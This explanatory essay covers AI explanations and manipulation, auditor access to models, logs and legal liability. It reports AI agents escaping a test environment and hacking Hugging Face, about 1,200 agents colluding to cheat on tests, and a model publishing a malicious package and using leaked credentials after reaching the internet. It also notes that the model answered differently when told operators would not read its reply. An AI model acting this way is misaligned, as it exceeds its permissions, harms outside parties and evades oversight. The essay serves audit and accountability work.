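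The study measured people's reported trust, not their behavior. It also had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations added. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues made this comparison in an older experiment, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). They asked 1,192 people to rate how true news headlines or trivia statements were, before and after an AI gave its verdict. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, and others also saw a reason for it.

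A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale, and adding a misleading explanation raised it by about 0.3 more. People who considered themselves well informed about a headline were no less affected. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less persuasive, which gives careful readers some defence. The explanations came from GPT-3, a model far weaker than today's, although the researchers selected its better attempts.

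### Is all persuasion manipulation?

A deployer could object that these worries condemn every explanation that influences anyone. A doctor chooses words to persuade a patient to take a necessary medicine, and a good salesperson mentions the features a customer cares about. Weller cites research, partly based on evolutionary theory, that regards communication as often more a way to manipulate than to inform.

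If all communication counts as manipulation, though, the word no longer distinguishes the doctor from someone selling a useless remedy. Both select what they say and want the listener to act. The difference is whether the listener would object to learning how they made the selection. A patient would probably not mind learning that the doctor chose the explanation that seemed clearest for them, but a shopper might well mind learning that a seller compared headphones with C because fewer people buy them after seeing B.

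This suggests testing an explanation by asking whether the audience would still accept it as a good reason if they knew how and why the deployer chose it. If its effect depends on hiding that information, the explanation is manipulative, even if every word is true. In the loan example, an applicant who learns that the lender mentioned only income because income leads to few disputes would have good reason to ask what else counted.

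A deployer can pass the test and still have an interest in the outcome. Shoppers already know that shops want to sell things, so a reminder of this should not change their minds. Some explanations with little content can also pass. Eiband and colleagues suggest that an app could use an empty explanation as a placeholder until it knows enough about a new user to give a real one. This would pass if the app told users it was a placeholder.

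A deployer can test how people would react. The shop could show some randomly chosen shoppers the comparison with C, and show others the same comparison with a note explaining why the shop left out B. If 40 in 1,000 buy A in the first group and 15 in the second, many of the first group's purchases depended on what the shop left out. Someone outside the sales team should write the note, or it could be selective too.

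The test can fail for people who trust a company or an algorithm so much that they would accept almost anything, and for young children, who cannot judge how someone chose an explanation. It also does not detect honest mistakes. A lender that unknowingly passes on a developer's wrong error rates is not manipulating its applicants, but they still suffer. Deployers therefore also need to check whether an explanation makes people more likely to accept recommendations that are known to be wrong, which they can do safely in a trial with invented cases.

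Fan and colleagues propose software that checks every figure and citation in an explanation and labels those it cannot verify. They have not tested it, but it could make invented evidence less persuasive. It would not help the shopper who sees only A and C, because all the figures shown are correct.

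## What do outside experts need to see to audit a system?

Users, applicants and deployers mostly depend on what a company chooses to tell them. In an audit, an independent expert tests the company's claims about its system, such as "age plays no part in our loan decisions", and compares the system and the company's practices with a standard, such as a law or the company's own policy. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define audits of the most advanced AI developers in roughly this way, and add that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI and would gain from more auditing, but an auditor's access does largely determine what an audit can establish.

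### Queries, internals and surrounding material

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of access. With *black-box* access, the auditor can only choose inputs and see the outputs. *White-box* access lets the auditor train the model further and inspect the model itself, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations, and its gradients, which show how a small change to an input or weight would alter the output. *Grey-box* access lies in between, for example when the auditor can see the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box* access covers surrounding material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

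| Access | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Wrong, biased or harmful outputs for the inputs the auditor tries | Failures that only rare inputs trigger; the causes of a fault |
| Internals | Weaknesses that are hard to find by guessing inputs; harmful abilities that training has only suppressed | Poor choices of data or method; harm that depends on how people use the system |
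| Surrounding material | Unrepresentative or illegal training data; shortcuts in development; faults the company found but did not publish | How the finished system behaves |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include queries, because they provide direct evidence about the system under audit. But nobody can try every input, so queries can reveal faults without proving that there are no others. For example, a model may have a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, and the auditor would have to guess the phrase to find it. Queries also do not show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter.

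Auditors with access to a model's gradients can use a program to calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small number of new examples can undo much of this training. Auditors who can retrain the model can therefore also find out what it might do if someone stole it or if customers could retrain it.

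Casper and colleagues also hoped that auditors could read activations to find evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot probably doesn't tailor its answers this way.

Later evidence supports using white-box access to attack or retrain a model more than using it to read the model's activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered harmful abilities that queries had missed. But tools for reading activations gave auditors little help in AuditBench and none in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues.

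Access to material beyond the system itself, such as its training data, helps auditors trace a fault to its source. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child sexual abuse that others had overlooked. Auditors can also use the company's own test results to see what it has not tested.

### Auditing the loan scorer

Suppose a regulator suspects that the invented lender treats applicants under 30 unfairly. An auditor with only query access can submit pairs of invented applicants who differ just in age and compare their scores. The auditor can also measure how much each input affects the score. An applicant with an income of 45 thousand euros and no missed payments scores 45 + 30 = 75 after six years in a job, but only 45 + 5 = 50 after one. The formula doesn't use age, but it gives more points for long employment, which few people under 30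 can have.

The auditor cannot learn from queries how many young applicants the lender refuses, because that depends on who applies. The auditor could estimate the number from public statistics on income and employment, but people who apply for loans may differ from the general population. So suppose the lender gives the auditor its records for 1,000 applicants.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
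| Applicants | 400 | 600 |
| Approved | 160 (40%) | 420 (70%) |
| Approved and repaid | 144 (90% of those approved) | 378 (90% of those approved) |
| Refused | 240 | 180 |

The answer depends on what the auditor means by fairness. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out several common measures:

- *Statistical parity* requires equal approval rates. The lender fails, with 40% against 70%.
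- *Predictive parity* requires that approved applicants in each group are equally likely to repay. The lender passes, with 90% in both groups.
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. The records cannot settle this, because nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

The lender could find out by lending to one in six refused applicants, chosen at random. Suppose 30 of the 40 younger borrowers in this trial repay (75%), and 15 of the 30 older ones (50%). Then about 180 of the 240 refused younger applicants would have repaid, and about 90 of the 180 older ones. The estimated share of good borrowers whom the formula refuses is

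under 30: 180 ÷ (144 + 180) = 56%

30 and over: 90 ÷ (378 + 90) = 19%

These estimates are rough because the trial is small, and running it leaves the lender with 25 bad loans. Without a trial, the auditor could look for refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere, although they may not be typical of refused applicants either. The lender could still truthfully advertise that its younger and older borrowers repay equally often.

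### Explanations from the audited company

Instead of records, the lender might offer an explanation of each refusal, such as a feature-importance chart that doesn't include age. These explanations would be weak evidence because the lender chooses the method and the cases. Researchers have shown that such explanations can look fair even when the deployed system discriminates. Popoola and Sheppard, who surveyed more than 300 publications, conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair.

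A chart for the loan formula could mislead people even if the lender doesn't intend it to. The chart would correctly leave out age, but the formula refuses more than half of the young people who would repay.

A model can also use the same information differently for two groups without this showing in its decisions. In an example from Popoola and Sheppard, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the model penalises one more heavily for debt. An auditor who compared only the decisions would miss this. An auditor who can query the model could increase both applicants' debts step by step and see whether it refuses one sooner.

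Auditors can rely more on tests they design themselves and on records of real decisions and their outcomes. They also need to confirm that the company has given them the system it uses. One way is to pick past decisions at random, run the recorded inputs through the supplied copy and compare the results with the original decisions. A mismatch could mean that the company uses a different version or an input it has not mentioned.

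*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) proposes using error rates and outcomes by group as warning signs. A company would have to disclose more if the differences between groups were large and it could not justify them. These figures do not reveal the formula, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold them. However, a lender without a trial like the one above does not know how often it wrongly refuses people.

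Explanations can still suggest what to test. If a chart shows that a system gives great weight to years in the job, that would be a good reason to compare its results across age groups.

### What evaluators get from frontier AI companies

Companies largely decide what outsiders may see of *frontier* models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that most evaluators could only query the models and sometimes read their written reasoning, and usually had days rather than weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, evaluators can run existing tests but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working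 days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Evaluators sometimes get an assurance instead of data. OpenAI once told METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which METR could not see.

METR has since obtained much deeper access at one company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot block publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture.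 METR may say publicly whether it considers these redactions justified.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows the value and limits of such access. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which nobody could learn by querying a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, doing roughly the work of 2.5 full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

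The public cannot check most of the evidence behind this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the October terms allowed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds are missing but still have to trust METR's judgement.

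METR's access also exposed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

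In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, is not meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR is funded by donations, but it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The November publications show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public, but they do not answer the objection about authority, because METR depends on Anthropic's continued consent, whereas a bank supervisor can rely on the law.

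OpenAI set narrower terms for an investigation by METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) says that the investigators took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

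OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, and almost all the data covered 7 to 13 July. But OpenAI says that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and that the breach of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July. The investigators could describe in detail how about 1,200 agents helped one another cheat on their tests, but they could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

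### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, a dispute arose over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

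According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face incident, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter also warns that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals have discouraged open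 disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. OpenAI could have a legitimate complaint if the researchers disclosed something the evaluators did not need. But if employees do not know what they may tell an evaluator, they are safest saying little, and the evaluator may never learn what is missing. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Written rules on what employees may share would protect both employees and the company.

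### What an audit costs the company

Deeper access brings security risks. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees a language model's word probabilities can work out parts of its design, and that evaluators who work with several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Attackers may also target the evaluators. METR reports two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only researchers directly involved know about unreleased models, which they refer to by codenames.

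Companies can reduce these risks without limiting auditors to querying the system. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors develop tests on a mock model, which the company then runs on the real one. Auditors who need full access could work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

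Audits also take staff time, because employees have to set up secure access and answer questions. A review lasting 20 working days can delay a release. The company may also change the model during the review, so the auditors test a different version from the one it releases. Charnock and colleagues recommend standard terms and a single contact person to save time.

Cofone and Strandburg warn that companies can use secrecy to hide bias or poor decisions, so they should not be the only judges of what to withhold.

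### When an audit certifies more than it tested

A weak audit can be worse than none. Casper and colleagues warn that it can create unjustified trust and so discourage closer scrutiny. In the loan case, an auditor with query access might correctly report that two applicants who differ only in age get the same score. The lender could then advertise its software as "independently audited for age discrimination", although the auditor never saw how many young people it refuses.

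Brundage and colleagues call this mistaking a part for the whole. A chatbot may pass every test while poor security at the company lets someone steal the model. Findings can also go out of date. If the lender raises its cut-off from 60 to 65, the approval rates in the audit no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the assumptions behind its findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true.

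Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers can see how far an auditor relied on the company's word. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider the third or fourth feasible yet.

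## How do records of a system's behaviour settle who is liable for harm?

After a system harms someone, investigators and courts need to know what the system and the people around it did on that occasion, and in what order. Traceability, the ability to reconstruct these events from records, helps them decide who is *liable*, meaning legally responsible for the harm and usually obliged to pay for it. An audit, by contrast, tests how a system behaves in general.

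### What a log has to contain

Suppose the refused loan applicant complains two years later. An investigator would need five things from the lender's log:

| Item | Example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Income 38, 4 years in the job, 1 missed payment | Whether the data were wrong |
| Version | The formula and cut-off in force that day | Which rule applied, and who had set it |
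| Output | 48 points, refuse | Whether the software followed the rule |
| Human actions | The loan officer confirmed the refusal | Whether a person could have prevented the mistake |
| Times | Score at 10:02:05, confirmation at 10:02:14 | Whether nine seconds allowed a real review |

Without the log, the lender could still write an explanation, but it might be wrong. Suppose the lender has since cut the points for each year in a job from five to three. The old application would now score 38 + 12 − 10 = 40, or 50 if the bank has also deleted the missed payment as an error. Both sums are correct, but the applicant's score at the time was 48. An explanation written after the harm also tends to come from someone who may have to pay for it.

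More complex systems need longer logs. A driverless car has to record what its sensors detected and how its software interpreted the data, many times a second. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so its log must contain the answer it gave.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with a human operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

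| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the pedestrian | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
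| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked only afterwards.

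The sensors had worked, but the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it could not work out that the pedestrian was walking across the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard for false alarms, but the operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe.

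The operator told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators report unusual events. Records contradicted this. The tablet had registered no input from her for about 19 minutes. Streaming service records showed that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds.

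The video from the car's forward camera could have misled investigators because it looks much darker than the road did. The pedestrian becomes visible in it only about two seconds before impact, which suggests that nobody could have stopped in time. But when police re-enacted the scene at night, an officer driving slowly could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

The car was about 350 feet from the pedestrian when the software first detected her. A rough calculation shows how much room that left. At 44 mph (19.8 metres per second), assume that a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 9 metres per second squared, which is roughly what police calculated the car could do:

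stopping distance = 19.8 × 1.5 + 19.8² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 51 metres, or 169 feet

This supports the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Company records pointed to decisions Uber had made before the crash. Uber had arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, its braking avoided a collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, although Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors. Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one a few months before the crash. It had video of its operators but rarely checked it, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

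The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little effort to keep them alert. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, as contributing factors. The NTSB treated the software's limitations as a known risk that Uber had failed to manage, not as a separate cause.

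These findings do not determine liability, because the NTSB does not assign legal fault and US law bars using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. But they show how much investigators can establish from thorough records. Uber supplied most of the data, and investigators compared it with data from the Volvo's factory-fitted recorders. The two sets matched where they overlapped.

### When the manufacturer holds the crash data

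People suing a manufacturer may have more trouble getting its data. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. While he bent down to look for his phone, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

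Angulo and Benavides's family needed the car's electronic data for their lawsuit, *Benavides v. Tesla*, but Tesla said it did not have the data. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the plaintiffs recovered a chip from the car and hired a hacker to decode it. According to an extract in FlowingData (2025), he found key data marked for deletion within minutes and confirmation that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

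In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish. The verdict does not show how much the dispute over the data influenced the jury.

In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla's appeal is pending. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the appeals court to overturn it, arguing that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot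 crash verdict*. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

The plaintiffs succeeded partly because the car still contained a second copy of the data and they found someone who could read it. A person harmed by software that runs only on a company's servers has no chip from which to recover the data.

### What an AI agent's transcript can establish

AI agents, which carry out long tasks largely on their own, can leave a transcript of each action, its result and the reasoning the model wrote before acting. In September 2026, Anthropic used such transcripts to assess four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been given a fictional target and told there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

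The transcript for one model, Claude Mythos 5, contains almost 1,900 actions. The model reached the internet at about action 30. By action 69, it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and did so around action 1,400. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model then used to enter a security company's live database.

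The transcript is much weaker evidence of why the model did this. In its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic concluded that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it had repeatedly written. In September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion from the model's own statements, because the model had explained away considerable evidence that the systems were real.

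Questioning Mythos 5 afterwards did not resolve the matter, because its answers changed with how researchers asked, while the record of its actions stayed the same. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be causing real harm. It normally acknowledged this in 13% of answers, but in 27% when they promised that its operators would not read the reply. When it acknowledged possible harm and they asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission 56% of the time.

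Transcripts also let researchers test what might have prevented the harm. In one test, they restarted Mythos 5 shortly before harmful actions and added a reminder to leave systems outside the task alone. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder came immediately before the action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns between the reminder and the action. In a lawsuit, such results could help show whether clearer instructions would have prevented the harm, although the reruns only approximated the original conditions.

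A court would need configuration records and contracts to establish who misconfigured the test and what Anthropic had agreed with the outside company that built it, because a transcript of the model's actions shows neither. Someone also has to find the right transcripts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 but missed a set that included an incident from January. It discovered the incident only after finding that set in August. It has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents independently.

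### Proving a defect under European law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), gives injured people a way to obtain such records. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, explicitly including software, whether or not they were careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release.

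Suppose a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist. The pedestrian can sue the robot's manufacturer and any other company that wrote faulty software for it. Normally, the pedestrian must prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult without seeing the robot's logs.

Article 9 addresses this difficulty. If the pedestrian presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a medical report and a witness statement, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters if the log consists of millions of sensor readings. The manufacturer can likewise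 ask for relevant evidence from the pedestrian.

Article 10 then tells courts when to presume what the pedestrian cannot prove:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
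| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Suppose a robot collides with a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and sues the manufacturer. If the manufacturer withholds the robot's log, the court will presume that the robot was defective. It will also presume that the defect caused the broken wrist if such an injury is typical of the defect. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, for example with a video of a cyclist pushing the robot into the pedestrian.

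The presumption that applies when proof is excessively difficult is especially relevant to machine learning. A log might record that the robot classified the pedestrian as a shadow, but not why. The pedestrian would then have to show only that a defect was likely. The directive does not define "likely", which leaves much to national courts.

Article 9 covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so it does not help the pedestrian if the manufacturer recorded nothing. The pedestrian could still argue that the missing log makes proof excessively difficult, but would have to show without the log that a defect was likely. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically once its postponed rules take effect. A claimant could then argue that a missing log itself breaks a mandatory safety rule.

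The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data not used for work. The refused loan applicant could not claim for the loss of the loan, and the security company whose database Claude entered could not claim at all.

### When the new rules apply

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive it replaces covers only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May. A car sold in 2024 generally remains under the old rules, so many accidents in the coming years will fall outside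 the new ones.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a country misses this deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault when an AI system caused harm. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026). The EU therefore has no general liability law specifically for AI, and fault-based claims depend on national law.

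The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 revived the debate. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect.

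The disagreement does not follow party lines exactly. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) is an interview with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks. Uuk names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers the AI Act sufficient for the risks from autonomous agents.

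The AI Act allows regulators to demand information and impose fines, but it does not compensate victims. The Product Liability Directive does not cover a business hacked by another company's experimental AI, so Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap. Whether that gap needs a new European law depends partly on how well national negligence laws already deal with such cases.

### Records that count against the people who keep them

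A company that keeps thorough records may be creating evidence for people who later sue it. Suppose a robot manufacturer expects its logs to reveal a defect in 40 of 100 accidents and to clear the company in the other 60. If victims would win only 25 of those cases without logs, the manufacturer saves money by recording nothing. If courts presumed a defect whenever logs were missing, and victims then won 80 cases, keeping logs would be cheaper. The Product Liability Directive clearly penalises withholding a log, but it is less clear whether it penalises never creating one.

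Courts can order companies to disclose private writing too. In March 2026, a US judge ordered OpenAI to give parts of its president's journal to newspapers and authors suing it for copyright infringement, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Employees who expect opposing lawyers to read their notes may raise safety concerns only in conversation, which leaves investigators with fewer written records and makes it hard to measure how often this happens.

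Missing records can also harm a company. Uber kept records of its video checks only when they revealed a violation, so it could not show how often it had checked its operators. US law bars the use of NTSB accident reports in damages suits. Such a rule may make companies more willing to cooperate with investigators, and victims can still seek the underlying evidence in court.

### Private conversations as evidence

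Chatbot logs contain users' words, often on matters they would tell few other people. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging copyright infringement. In 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought this demand and restored users' control over their chats.

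The newspapers also wanted to read conversations to see how ChatGPT produced text that they say infringes their copyright. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI had proposed searching for relevant conversations and producing only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that a district judge rejected this alternative and upheld the order in January 2026.

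Analytics Insight reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the newspapers' articles, which would leave only about 2,000 of the 20 million relevant. But the newspapers had reason not to let OpenAI choose the evidence, and a search for their names could miss copied passages that did not mention the source. The unrelated conversations can also be useful, because they show how rare copying is.

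The court relied on two safeguards. OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted who could see the logs. These reduce the risk to the users, none of whom had any part in the dispute, but someone who describes an unusual illness and a small workplace may be recognisable without a name.

OpenAI says it has complied with the order. In March 2026, the magistrate judge ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. The court dismissed some of the Times's claims in August, but in autumn 2026 the parties were still arguing over the central issue of *fair use*, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

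Deleting logs sooner would protect users but could leave victims without evidence. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally must sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, and within ten years of the product's release. A cautious manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep records for ten years.

One compromise is to save detailed data only around an accident. The Volvo's factory-fitted modules in Tempe kept between 8 and 15 seconds. If Uber's system had made a recording that short, it could have captured all the misclassifications, but not the operator's glances at the phone over half an hour or the months in which Uber rarely checked its videos. This approach also works only if something triggers the recording. A crash does so immediately, whereas Anthropic took about seven months to discover what its agent had done in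 January.

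## What does public disclosure do for society?

A court can order a company to hand over records after someone has suffered harm. Supporters of public disclosure hope to prevent some of that harm by giving companies and governments a reason to behave better. For this to work, an organisation has to publish information, someone who understands it has to read it, and that person has to be able to impose consequences for bad conduct.

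Suppose the invented lender publishes its loan formula. A statistician at a consumer group notices that giving five points for every year in a job counts heavily against young applicants, and a newspaper runs the story. The lender will probably change the formula if a regulator can fine it or borrowers can easily go to a rival, but otherwise it can wait for people to lose interest.

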